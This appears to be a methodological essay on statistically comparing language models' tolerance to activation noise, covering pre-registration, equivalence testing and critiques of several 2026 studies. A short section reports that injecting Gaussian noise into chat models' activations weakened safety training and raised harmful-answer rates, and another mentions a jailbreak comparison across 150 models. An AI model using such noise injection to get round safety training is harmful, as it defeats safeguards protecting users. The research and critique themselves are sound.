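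The method could show whether noise of a given strength changes one model's answers, but it is easy to misuse when comparing two models. Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act as someone else. "Act as a child" had the same effect size, 0.27, for GPT-4 and the much older GPT-2, but it was significant at the 5% level only for GPT-2. Counting significant results would therefore make GPT-2 look more sensitive to this instruction. Rauba and colleagues conclude from the pattern of significant results that smaller models are less robust than larger ones, but claiming that one model is more fragile than another requires testing the difference between their effects.

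They also recommend a correction for testing many changes at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 16 tests at an overall level of 5% would each use 0.3%. Reblitz-Richardson applied the endpoint rule once, to an average over 16 layers. Applying its SD condition to each layer separately, with four seeds, would produce at least one false fall about 70% of the time if the layers varied independently. Layers of one model don't vary independently, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 7%.

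### Failing the rule does not make two models equal

A result can fail the endpoint rule because the difference is too small or because the estimate is too imprecise. Suppose critical noise differs by 0.5 between two models, with four seeds and a seed SD of 0.1 for each. The 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.67, which excludes zero but lies entirely below the minimum difference the rule requires. If the difference is instead 1.5 and the seed SD is 2.0, the interval runs from −2.0 to 5.0, and either model could be much more fragile than the other. It would be misleading to report either result as "no difference found".

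Rauba and colleagues say that a non-significant result means only that their test detected no shift in meaning. They compared eight models' answers with GPT-4's, and only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M, a very small model, differed significantly. Their conference poster lists p-values from 0.10 to 0.67 for the other six, including GPT-2. GPT-2's result is more likely to reflect samples too small to detect a difference than a real similarity to GPT-4 in answering healthcare questions.

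The poster also shows how much such a test can miss. The researchers changed details in patient records that should affect the medical advice, such as cholesterol level, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have mattered, depending on the model. Some models may have ignored the new information, and the test may have missed some real changes, but the detection rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

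To show that two models are about equally fragile, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The endpoint rule's minimum of 1.0 is a natural choice. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −1.0 and 1.0, the researcher can call the models equivalent within that margin. When the true difference is 1.0 or more in either direction, the chance of wrongly calling them equivalent is at most 5%. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the margin.

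Establishing equivalence usually takes more seeds than detecting a large difference. With four seeds per model and a seed SD of 0.84 for both, the 90% interval extends 1.15 either side of the measured difference, so it can't fit inside a margin of 1.0 even if the two averages are identical. About 13 seeds per model would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence at that margin if the two models had exactly the same tolerance. A margin of 0.5 would take about 50. Few researchers can afford that many pre-training runs, so most studies that find no difference between two training recipes should report the interval and leave the question open.

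## Fixing the rule before the data are seen

A false-positive rate of 5% holds only for an analysis that the researcher would have run whatever the data looked like. A noise comparison involves many choices before anyone runs a test, and if the results influence even one of them, the real rate is higher, usually by an amount nobody can work out.

### How many analyses a comparison permits

Each choice below has at least three options that a researcher could justify to most reviewers.

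| Choice | Three options |
|---|---|
| Noise type | Added to the probe's averaged input, added to each token, or multiplicative |
| Grid | Five levels up to 10, seven levels up to 100, or the exact formula |
| Accuracy threshold | 0.6, 0.75, or halfway between clean accuracy and chance |
| Layers | Mean of all layers, median of all layers, or late layers only |
| Normalization | None, RMS or whitening |
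| Checkpoints | The last one, an average of the last few, or those at which both models had read the same amount of text |
| Seeds | Four, ten or twenty per model |
| Exclusions | None, layers with low clean accuracy, or runs with a jump in training loss |

Three options on each of the first six choices give 3⁶ = 729 analyses, and all eight choices give 6,561.

These choices can reverse a conclusion. For example, Reblitz-Richardson's figures for the standard probe support several answers to whether OLMo-2 1B became more fragile between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while probe accuracy stayed level.

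| How critical noise is measured | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw noise, five levels, all layers | 10.0 | 6.12 | −39% |
| Raw noise, five levels, early layers | 10.0 | 1.8 | −82% |
| Raw noise, five levels, late layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | none |
| Raw noise, seven levels, all layers | 18.3 | 4.7 | −74% |
| RMS-normalized noise, all layers | 13.8 | 15.0 | +9% |

Reblitz-Richardson published all of these, so readers can see the disagreement. A paper that contained only one row would have looked just as careful.

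When two models don't really differ, 14 independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false positive about half the time. The 729 analyses are far from independent because they use the same models and sentences, but this only partly reduces the risk. If the test statistics of any two analyses have a correlation of 0.8, at least one of the 729 will be significant 54% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, this will still happen 20% of the time.

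A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. At the 1% level, with a correlation of 0.8, someone who searches all 729 analyses for a significant result still has a false-positive rate of about 20%.

The same problem can arise with a single test. Suppose a researcher plots critical noise by layer, notices that two models differ mainly in the late layers, and tests only those. If the curves had separated in the early layers instead, the researcher would have tested those. The false-positive rate depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, which readers can't know and the researcher may not know either.

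### How much analysts' choices matter in practice

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) measured this directly in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five analysts per claim. The 457 analysts tested the claims however they thought best and reported one main result per analysis.

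Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Every analyst agreed with the original on only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts who rated their own expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This is mildly encouraging for noise studies, which are experiments.

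The average effect was also smaller on reanalysis, at 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 originally. We would expect this if the original researchers had tended to choose analyses that gave larger effects, which registration is meant to prevent. However, Aczel and colleagues point out that the reanalysts may have leaned towards smaller effects. The reanalysts could also see the original studies, which may have influenced their choices. The project measured how much freedom analysts have, so we can't use it to estimate how much registration would have changed the results.

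Aczel and colleagues registered one of their own choices in advance, the rule that two results count as the same if they differ by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. Under that rule, 34% of the reanalyses qualified, compared with 57% under a tolerance of 0.20. They report both figures, and because they registered the narrower tolerance, readers can be sure they didn't choose it to make the published literature look worse.

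Instead of choosing one analysis, researchers can run a multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of choices and reports the full range of results. This suits noise comparisons well because most of the choices apply to saved activations and need little extra computing. If nearly all the combinations agree, the choices hardly matter. But counting how many agree is a poor decision rule, because a third of the combinations in the list above use raw noise, which can mislead in any comparison between families, even if hundreds of them are run.

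### A registration for comparing two families

Suppose a researcher suspects that family A is more fragile than family B. A registration for testing this could fit on a page. The numbers here are suggestions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Base models from family A tolerate less noise than base models of similar size from family B |
| Models | Six pairs, matched in size to within 20%, with the exact checkpoint of each model |
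| Primary measure | Critical noise of a logistic-regression probe, from the exact formula, on RMS-normalized activations; threshold halfway between clean accuracy and chance; median over layers |
| Unit of replication | The pair of models, which yields one number: A's critical noise divided by B's |
| Seeds | 20 data splits per model, the same for both models in a pair, averaged before taking the ratio |
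| Exclusions | Layers with clean accuracy below 0.75; pairs in which either model loses more than half its layers |
| Minimum difference | A ratio of 0.80, or 1.25 in the other direction |
| Test | Confidence interval for the average ratio over the six pairs, from a t-test on the logarithms |

The test uses logarithms because 0.80 and 1.25 are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale. The researcher applies the exclusions before calculating any critical noise, so a disappointing ratio can't influence which pairs remain.

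The registration also specifies how to interpret each possible result. The first line that fits applies.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely below 0.80 | Family A is more fragile, by enough to matter |
| The 95% interval lies entirely above 1.25 | Family B is more fragile, by enough to matter |
| The 90% interval lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25 | Any difference is too small to matter |
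| The 95% interval excludes 1 | One family is more fragile, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

Suppose the six ratios are 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.66, 0.90 and 0.75. Family A tolerates less noise in every pair, and the average ratio is 0.73. The 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.85, so the fourth reading applies. The researcher can say that A is more fragile, but not that it is 27% more fragile or that the difference reaches the minimum.

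A researcher should check beforehand whether the design can give a clear answer. If the ratio typically varies by about 30% from pair to pair, even a true ratio of 0.6 will satisfy the first reading only about half the time. A researcher who expects that much variation should find more pairs or accept a smaller minimum. More data splits would help only if much of the variation comes from the measurements.

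The registration should also list any results the researcher has already seen. If the plan has to change, for example because a model won't load or a probe won't train, the researcher can add a dated amendment giving the reason and, where possible, report the result under both plans.

### What a dated record can prove

A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, keeps a dated copy of the plan that the researcher can't quietly alter. The researcher can edit a private note at any time, and may misremember which version came first.

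A public code repository falls in between, because it records a date for every change but researchers can set those dates themselves and rewrite the history. A checksum, a short string of characters computed from a file, is more reliable if the researcher posts it somewhere with an independent date. In practice, any change to the file changes the checksum. Reblitz-Richardson publishes one for the sentence pairs, which lets others confirm they have the same data. Publishing a checksum of the decision rule before the experiment would have fixed the rule's wording and date without revealing the plan.

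Even a reliable registration date doesn't show that the data came later. In a clinical trial that lasts for years, a plan dated before the first patient enrols must predate the data. But the three extra seeds for OLMo-2 1B took less than an hour, so someone could run the experiment in the morning and register the prediction in the afternoon. Registration wouldn't stop a dishonest researcher from doing this, but it would still prevent honest ones from drifting towards favourable choices.

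Pre-registration protects better when the researcher can't have seen the data. Another person could write the test sentences after registration, or the researcher could register a prediction about an unreleased model. Drawing the seeds from a public lottery after registration would stop anyone from trying several seeds first, but this helps little when all seeds give similar results.

Registration still allows the exploration that machine learning depends on, because it only requires researchers to separate what they predicted from what they discovered. Nobody could have registered the activation-scale confound, for example, without already suspecting it. Researchers can explore freely on one pair of models, then register the resulting prediction for other pairs. They also need pilot runs to choose settings such as the probe's penalty, and they can do these on models outside the comparison.

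Registration matters somewhat less when anyone can rerun the code, because an outsider who doubts the choice of threshold can often try another within minutes. But outsiders can do this only if the researcher releases the activations or the models, and a rerun with the original settings repeats the original choices. For claims about training recipes, outsiders also depend on the runs that the developer chose to release.

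### Registered predictions about language models

Three studies from 2026 fixed predictions in advance, and their results show how much depends on the rule and on the new data.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning models write "wait" before they recheck a step. They suspected that models learn the word from their training text and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, rarely introduces it. They fixed their predictions before the main run and registered a threshold of 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, below which they would treat the word as nearly absent.

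In 17 of 18 reinforcement-learning runs on models that lacked the word, its frequency stayed below the threshold. The exception was a run on Qwen3-4B, where it reached 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Models that clearly use the word mostly write it between one and five times per 1,000 tokens, so a threshold of 0.3 would have seemed reasonable, and all 18 runs would have fallen below it. Because the lower threshold was registered in advance, the Qwen3-4B run had to be counted as an exception.

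Kou and colleagues applied their threshold less consistently to models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. They report that 13 of 14 wrote the word at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The remaining model wrote it 0.2 times, which is still well above the registered threshold, so the count should be 14 of 14. Their rule also has no inconclusive outcome. After OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pre-training, the word's frequency was 0.04, which counts as nearly absent, but the 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.06.

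Chang and colleagues compared 150 models' responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). They fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting it before the corresponding experiment. An appendix lists the predictions for the 25 data recipes and the smaller models next to the observed results, and separates the tested predictions from exploratory findings. This lets readers count failures as well as successes, which is difficult when a paper includes only the predictions that came true.

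They also checked the automated judge, which decided whether each response was a refusal, against human labels for 1,200 responses. Two authors each labelled every response independently, without knowing which model had written it or what the judge had decided. They then settled their disagreements before comparing any labels with the judge's. If they had done this afterwards, they could have resolved close cases in the judge's favour without realising it. Noise studies that rely on human or automated scoring could use the same procedure.

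The third study shows how a registered prediction can appear to succeed with very little support from the new data. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) gave language-model agents, which solve a problem in several steps, altered versions of the same question. Some versions changed the wording through paraphrases or synonyms, while others changed only the presentation, through reordering, formatting or an irrelevant sentence. They measured how much more often the agent's answer changed with the wording than with the presentation. Both kinds of change disturb the input text, but in a more structured way than random typos.

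They used their original results to divide combinations of model, task and method into two groups. Group A had capable models on manageable tasks, and Group B had weak models or difficult mathematics. They predicted that in Group A, changes in wording would matter more than changes in presentation. They then froze the analysis before testing an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Combinations tested | Gap in Group A (percentage points) | Gap in Group B (percentage points) | A minus B |
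|---|---|---|---|
| 28 original | +13.0 | −1.6 | 14.6 |
| 6 with the new model | +1.08 | +0.38 | 0.70 |
| All 34 | +10.0 | −1.4 | 11.4 |

With the new model, the difference between the groups was about a twentieth of its original size. The gap was positive in three of the four new Group A combinations, but chance alone would produce at least three out of four 31% of the time. Zhang and Guo report no test on the six new combinations alone. Their headline p-value of 0.00096 comes from all 34 combinations, including the 28 that suggested the groups. Those 28 had a p-value of 0.0006, so adding the new results slightly weakened the evidence.

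The new model also belongs to the same family as two models in the original set, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it can't show whether the pattern extends to new families. Zhang and Guo don't explain how the original 28 combinations relate to the 68 in the paper's main analysis. Of the 28, 14 had no positive gap, compared with only 4 of the 68, so the 28 can't simply be a subset of the 68 measured in the same way.

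A better registration would have named the new combinations as the only data for the test and said how large a difference would count as confirmation. Six combinations from one model would probably have been too few for a clear answer, and the researchers could have worked this out before running them. To their credit, Zhang and Guo report a registered comparison that found no significant difference. Agents recovered from a wrong turn in 2.4% of cases after wording changes and 2.0% after presentation changes (p = 0.23).

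### The timing of the OLMo-2 rule

Reblitz-Richardson's paper does not link to a dated record of the endpoint rule, and the public package page for *DeepSteer* describes the fragility test but no decision rule. The paper lists a released file that records how the rule was applied, and the code repository's history might show whether the rule was there before the three extra seeds ran. Until someone produces a dated version, it is safer to describe the rule as stated by the researcher than as publicly registered.

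The timing creates a second problem because the four seeds, 42 to 45, include the original run (seed 42), which came before the replication. If the decline in that run prompted the rule, the same decline then counted towards passing it. If Reblitz-Richardson also chose steps 7,000 and 30,000 after seeing the original curve, the fall for seed 42 is probably larger than usual, since 37 checkpoints offer 666 pairs to choose from.

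The published averages and SDs are enough to show that the result passes the rule without seed 42. With four results, no single one can lie more than 1.5 SDs from their average. At step 7,000, where the average is 4.65 and the SD is 0.84, seed 42 can be at most 1.26 above the average, which would leave the other three with an average of 4.23. At step 30,000, it can be at most 0.42 below the average of 2.46, which would leave the others at 2.60. So the three new seeds must show an average fall of at least 1.63. Their SD can't exceed 1.03 at either checkpoint, so they pass the rule on their own. They also pass if the published SDs were calculated by dividing by four instead of three.

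The remaining seeds aren't independent of seed 42 even after it is removed, because any two splits share an average of 128 of their 160 training pairs and all four seeds use the same pre-training run. Anyone who had seen the decline in seed 42 could reasonably have expected it in the others, so even a rule known to predate the other results would have been an easy test to pass.

A dated rule also wouldn't have corrected the measure, since the rule uses raw noise, and raw critical noise can fall simply because the activations shrink. Before running the normalized control, Reblitz-Richardson did say that the broader findings would be undermined if the difference between early and late layers vanished under normalized noise, or if the difference between copies fine-tuned on moral statements and copies fine-tuned on natural text vanished.

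Stating this in advance was good practice, but "vanished" was too vague. Normalization made both differences much smaller but removed neither, so readers could disagree about whether they had vanished. A numerical limit, such as a ratio below 1.5 between late and early layers, would have given a definite answer.

A more demanding test would use a model on which nobody has yet measured the decline. Reblitz-Richardson had not run the context-dependent sentences on OLMo-3 7B, and suggests two explanations that a larger model could help distinguish. If the decline in the 1B model occurs because its training text rarely reinforces these sentences, it should also appear in a larger model trained on similar text. If it occurs because probe accuracy is only 0.77, which leaves little room above the threshold, it should be smaller in a model with higher probe accuracy.

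Reblitz-Richardson adds that either outcome would refine the paper's account of the order in which the model learns "without overturning it". A registration for the 7B model should include a result that would count against the claim. The obvious choice is normalized critical noise that stays level throughout training, since there would then be no change for either explanation to account for.

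## Which differences between model families hold up

Most published comparisons of noise fragility use one pre-training run of each model. Their error is therefore at least as large as the variation between runs, and at best they can show that one named model tolerates less noise than another. None of the studies of internal noise below reports a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether two models differ. The studies vary more in whether they disturbed the models equally, and most of the verdicts depend on whether they did.

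### A sparse model and a dense one

*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, Ai2's mixture-of-experts model. In each OLMoE layer, a router picks 8 of 64 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token and takes a weighted average of their outputs. OLMo-2 1B is a dense model, so each layer sends every token through the same feedforward block. The two models are otherwise well matched, since both have 16 layers with 2,048 activations each and use similar numbers of parameters per token (1.3 billion in OLMoE and 1.5 billion in OLMo-2 1B).

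At the best layer, the standard moral probe was 99.0% accurate in both OLMoE and OLMo-2 1B. Mean critical noise was 0.92 for OLMoE and 3.81 for OLMo-2 1B, which Reblitz-Richardson reports as a 4.2-fold gap. Accuracy at each noise level was averaged over ten noise draws, but the comparison used only one data split and one checkpoint of each model.

The noise was raw and the grid had five levels. The published means and layer counts are enough to work out how many layers had each value.

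| Critical noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE layers | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 1B layers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

For these two checkpoints, OLMoE almost certainly tolerates less raw noise than OLMo-2 1B, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The medians, 0.3 and 3, differ tenfold, while three layers at the top of the grid supply nearly half of OLMo-2 1B's mean. A figure caption in the same paper gives different means, 0.84 and 4.25, and a 5.1-fold gap. A single layer moving from 3 to 10 would account for the whole change in OLMo-2 1B's mean.

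Clean accuracy in the first four layers also differed, at 79–86% for OLMoE and 94–97% for OLMo-2 1B. Under the formula for linear probes, a probe with 95.5% accuracy has about 1.4 times the critical noise of one with 82% accuracy, even if the sentences lie equally far from the boundary in both.

A companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, repeats the comparison with six probes per layer, one for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care or loyalty. Each probe had only 32 training pairs, compared with 192 for the pooled probe. The means were 5.0 for OLMo-2 1B and 2.2 for OLMoE, a raw gap of 2.3-fold. So the same two models differ by a factor of two, four, five or ten, depending on the probe and the average used.

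When noise was scaled to each layer's activations, the 2.3-fold gap shrank to about 1.2, which the paper takes as a sign that activation scale drives the raw difference. But the noise grid stopped at 10, and the scaled means were 10.0 for OLMo-2 1B and 8.2 for the other model. A mean of 10.0 means that every probe at every layer of OLMo-2 1B reached the grid's maximum. Its true tolerance could be 12 or 40, so the scaled gap could be much larger than 1.2. The gap could also be smaller, because the grid can exaggerate a slight difference. If the activations have been kept, the exact formula would give the actual gap without running either model again.

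### Why the sparse model might be more fragile

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the gap to "output dilution", in which averaging over experts makes the feedforward output so small that a fixed amount of noise overwhelms it. On the same 100 texts, OLMo-2 1B's feedforward outputs varied 74 times as much as OLMoE's on average, and between 5 and 167 times as much in individual layers.

The measurement is useful, but it doesn't explain the critical noise. The main comparison added noise to the full hidden state, which also includes the contributions of earlier layers. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that these earlier contributions dominate. The relevant scale is therefore the size of the whole state, which could be large even if one block's contribution is tiny.

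Averaging alone is also too weak to produce a 74-fold difference. The average of eight unrelated outputs of equal size is smaller than each of them by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The remaining factor of 26 must have another source, such as smaller outputs from the experts. The two models also differ in training data, settings and training length, according to the paper's limitations section. By Reblitz-Richardson's count, OLMoE was trained on about 5.1 trillion tokens and OLMo-2 1B on about 2.2 trillion, so longer training could have contributed to the gap.

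*Output Dilution* says in its abstract that checkpoints from OLMoE's training confirm that the effect is architectural. The 11 checkpoints show that no expert came to specialize in moral content, but they are not evidence about fragility, because Reblitz-Richardson did not measure critical noise at any of them. They also all come from one pre-training run.

A better test would use other mixture-of-experts models. The paper predicts that models that use a smaller share of their experts will be more fragile, and suggests Mixtral as a possible example. But Mixtral uses 2 of its 8 experts (25%), compared with 12.5% for OLMoE, so the prediction implies that Mixtral should be less fragile than OLMoE. A pre-registration of this test should state the expected direction.

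### A larger model and a smaller one

The moral-knowledge paper also reports that OLMo-2 7B is "uniformly more robust" than OLMo-2 1B, with a mean critical noise of 10.6 against 5.0. Across the six kinds of moral concern, the 7B model's lowest mean (6.9) was higher than the 1B model's highest (5.6). All six results come from the same two models, so they are not six replications.

The 7B grid went up to 100, but the 1B mean of 5.0 comes from the comparison with OLMoE, where the grid stopped at 10 and a mean of 10.6 would have been impossible. The noise was also unscaled, and the 7B model has 4,096 activations per layer instead of 2,048. If the additional activations carry the moral signal as strongly as the others, doubling the total raises critical noise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. That would be a real gain in redundancy for the probe, but it wouldn't show that the model itself relies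 on the extra activations. The twofold difference is unproven until someone measures both models on one grid with scaled noise.

Numbers from different papers need similar care. Reblitz-Richardson gives a mean critical noise of 6.19 for OLMo-3 7B late in its first stage of pre-training. That figure comes from the pooled probe and the five-level grid, so it can't be compared with OLMo-2 7B's 10.6 to conclude that OLMo-3 7B is more fragile.

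### Eight models and two kinds of noise

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* reports the widest gap in any of these studies, a 68-fold difference between models' limits. The researchers disturbed one of two sentences in a prompt and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. A model's limit is the last strength tested before its accuracy fell below 95%.

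The 68-fold range is for raw Gaussian noise, so it may reflect only how large each model's activations are. But the same study contains a way to check this, because it also found each model's limit for dropout. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. For an activation of size x, the variance of the result is

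x²/(1 − p) − x² = x² × p/(1 − p)

so the disturbance has a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times the activation's own size. Dropout is therefore automatically matched to scale. Doubling every activation doubles the disturbance too.

| Model | Gaussian limit (σ) | Dropout limit (p) | Dropout limit relative to activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
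| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.014 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

The last column is calculated from the published limits. Relative to activation size, the models' limits differ by a factor of 2.7 instead of 68, and their order changes. Gemma4-31B moves from sixth to second, and Qwen3-14B from third to joint last. The rank correlation between the published and relative limits is only about 0.4.

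Dropout does the most damage to the largest activations, so it isn't a perfect substitute for scaled Gaussian noise. A model that keeps important information in a few very large activations might tolerate one better than the other. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the 68-fold range is that the models' activations differ in size.

The Gaussian limits of the three Qwen models differ by a factor of 5.5, more than the difference between Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their dropout limits are nearly the same, but so are those of Llama and Mistral. Neither measure therefore shows a level of fragility specific to the Qwen family.

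Seed-OSS-36B had the highest limit for both kinds of disturbance, and for dropout it was 1.7 times the next highest. Chance in the measurement is unlikely to explain this difference, since each accuracy had a standard error below 0.71 percentage points. The difference could still be particular to one training run, and the study tested no other Seed model.

Olmo3.1-32B often answered "neither" to the researchers' main question, so they scored it by comparing only the two permitted answers. Under the scoring used for the other models, its limits would have been 0.07 for Gaussian noise and 0.58 for dropout. Its place in the Gaussian order would be the same, and it would still be third for dropout.

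### Memorized text in six families

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families, including three generations of OLMo. They gave each model 32 tokens from a document in its own training data and checked how many of the next 32 it reproduced. They then added Gaussian noise after the first layer, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.5 times the RMS of the activations there.

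StarCoder, a family trained on code, changed most under noise, and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, changed least. Chen and colleagues found that StarCoder and Pythia have relatively large first-layer activations and OpenLLaMA the smallest. So the families with large activations looked less robust, even though scaling the noise should have removed the influence of activation size. Raw noise would have made them look more robust.

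Chen and colleagues suggest that larger activations lead to more noise in absolute terms. That alone shouldn't matter if the signal is larger by the same factor. It could matter in at least two ways, but neither has been tested here.

Each later layer adds its output to a running total that already contains the noise. These additions soon outweigh both the original signal and the noise if the first layer's activations are small, but the noise remains a substantial part of the total for longer if those activations are large.

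Second, a few extreme activations can inflate the RMS. In a layer with 2,048 activations, two of size 50 and the rest of size 1, the RMS is 1.85. Noise at half the RMS is then 0.93 times the size of an ordinary activation, nearly twice what the researcher intended. Chen and colleagues calculated one RMS over all tokens and activations, so a few extreme tokens could have the same effect. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the median absolute activation would show whether extreme values are responsible.

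Another problem is that the measure of damage can be larger for a model simply because it memorized more. Chen and colleagues compared the distributions of scores with and without noise using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. StarCoder reproduced nearly 10% of sequences in full, about 100 times the rate for OLMo1. If noise reduced half of these perfect scores to zero in both families, it would add about 0.05 to StarCoder's distance but only 0.0005 to OLMo1's, although both had lost the same share.

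OLMo1 looks much worse when judged by proportional loss. According to the paper's appendix, the peak for fully memorized text in OLMo1 7B fell from nearly 0.1 to 0.001 under noise, a loss of about 99%. The main comparison still groups OLMo1 with the other families that "share a similar curve".

The appendix also gives the share of fully memorized sequences that came from structured text, mainly code and mathematics. This share doesn't depend on how much a model memorized.

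| Model | No noise | Noise at 0.5 × RMS | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo1 7B | 49.7% | 91.3% | +41.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 44.7% | 55.9% | +11.2 |
| OLMo3 7B | 49.0% | 54.2% | +5.2 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 61.3% | 61.8% | +0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 74.3% | 91.1% | +16.8 |
| OLMo2 13B | 43.9% | 45.2% | +1.3 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 58.7% | 58.6% | −0.1 |

In OLMo1 7B and Pythia 12B, noise wiped out memorized prose much more thoroughly than memorized code. In the OpenLLaMA models, it hardly changed the balance between the two. The size of the change follows generation order across the three OLMo models at 7B, and it was smaller at 32B than at 7B for both OLMo2 and OLMo3.

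This evidence is more persuasive than the ranking by distance, but it doesn't measure tolerance directly, because a model that lost half of everything would show no change. Each model also had to be tested on its own training data, so the text differed between families. The categories differed too, with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, counted as structured text for Pythia but as semi-structured for OLMo1.

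Chen and colleagues report no repeated noise draws. This matters less than usual because they sampled 300,000 sequences from each type of text, so random variation in the noise should mostly average out. Repeating the comparison across models is more important. The published figures allow comparisons between Pythia and OpenLLaMA at two similar sizes, about 3B and 12–13B. Pythia's balance changed more in both, but two comparisons would agree half the time by chance.

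### Raw noise at matched layers

The measurements above contradict Reblitz-Richardson's advice that raw noise is safe for comparing architectures at matched layers. Chen and colleagues measured the first layer of every model and found that activation size varied widely between families, with an especially large value for StarCoder 7B. Comparing models at the same layer therefore doesn't match their activation scale.

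Raw noise levels aren't safe to compare even between copies of one model, because the copies' activations can differ in size. Reblitz-Richardson re-examined the fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B and found that activations in the copy trained on short moral statements were about 10% smaller than in the two trained on natural text, and 15–20% smaller in deep layers. The exact formula gave a critical noise of 2.90 for the first copy, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the others. The order stayed the same after normalization, with values of 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87.

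Reblitz-Richardson attributes about two-thirds of the gap to scale, because the average difference from the copy trained on tales shrank from 1.34 in raw units to 0.44 in multiples of the RMS. But the RMS is about 2.4 in raw units, so the change of units would have shrunk the difference by more than half even if every copy had the same scale.

Ratios avoid this problem. The two natural-text copies tolerated 1.42 and 1.60 times as much raw noise as the copy trained on moral statements, and 1.28 and 1.36 times as much normalized noise. Normalization removed about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The result is therefore somewhat stronger than its author claims, although each copy comes from one fine-tuning run.

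Reblitz-Richardson's *Output Dilution* describes raw critical noise as a "scale meter" and says that the comparison with OLMoE measures scale "exactly as intended". That is a reasonable use of raw noise, but it changes the claim from how securely OLMoE has learned the moral distinction to how large its activations are.

### Noise and safety training

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added raw Gaussian noise throughout a range of chat models and asked them for harmful content. Over 12 trials, noise increased the rate of harmful answers in most of the models, by up to 27%.

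The noise range was chosen separately for each model so that the score differed significantly from the score without noise and the model still wrote coherent text. Requiring a significant difference partly builds significant results into the design. Because the ranges differ, the sizes of the increases can't be used to rank the models, so they don't support the observation that Gemma 7B was less resilient than Gemma 2B.

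Shahani and Scheutz found no noise level at which Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers in coherent text. As noise increased, the model went straight from refusing to writing nonsense or nothing. Activation size largely cancels out in this contrast, because it affects both of the failures being compared within the same model.

Confirming the contrast would still require a finer search, because harmful answers could appear in a narrow range between two of the noise levels Shahani and Scheutz tested. They attribute the contrast to Qwen2.5's extra stage of reinforcement learning, but their only evidence is one model that differs from the others in many ways.

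### Fifty noise seeds and one trained model

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) ran about 37 million picture-naming attempts with LLaVA 1.6 13B, a model that answers questions about images. They damaged the model with multiplicative weight noise, which scales with the size of the weights, and used 50 noise seeds, many more than the other studies. They wanted to know whether the pictures that the damaged model gets wrong are also difficult for 88 people with aphasia.

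For six of the eight response types, the model's rates for individual pictures correlated with the patients' rates, with coefficients of 0.32 to 0.50. For the other two, where a patient says a similar-sounding word or an unrelated invented one, the correlations were close to zero. The two halves of the seeds gave almost identical results, with a reliability above 0.998.

Yang and colleagues treat each seed as an independent replication and describe the result as "a stable, reproducible property of the architecture". The reliability shows that 50 seeds are plenty to average out the noise draws. It doesn't show whether another model with the same architecture would behave the same way, because every seed damaged the same trained weights.

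Four other models, each with 7 billion parameters, gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct answers. With 175 pictures, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.08, so these four can't be told apart without more pictures, however many noise seeds are used. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the models differ, and they leave the effects of size and attention design to a separate comparison in which all the models run on the same software. Their study is good evidence about one model, but it doesn't establish a difference between families.

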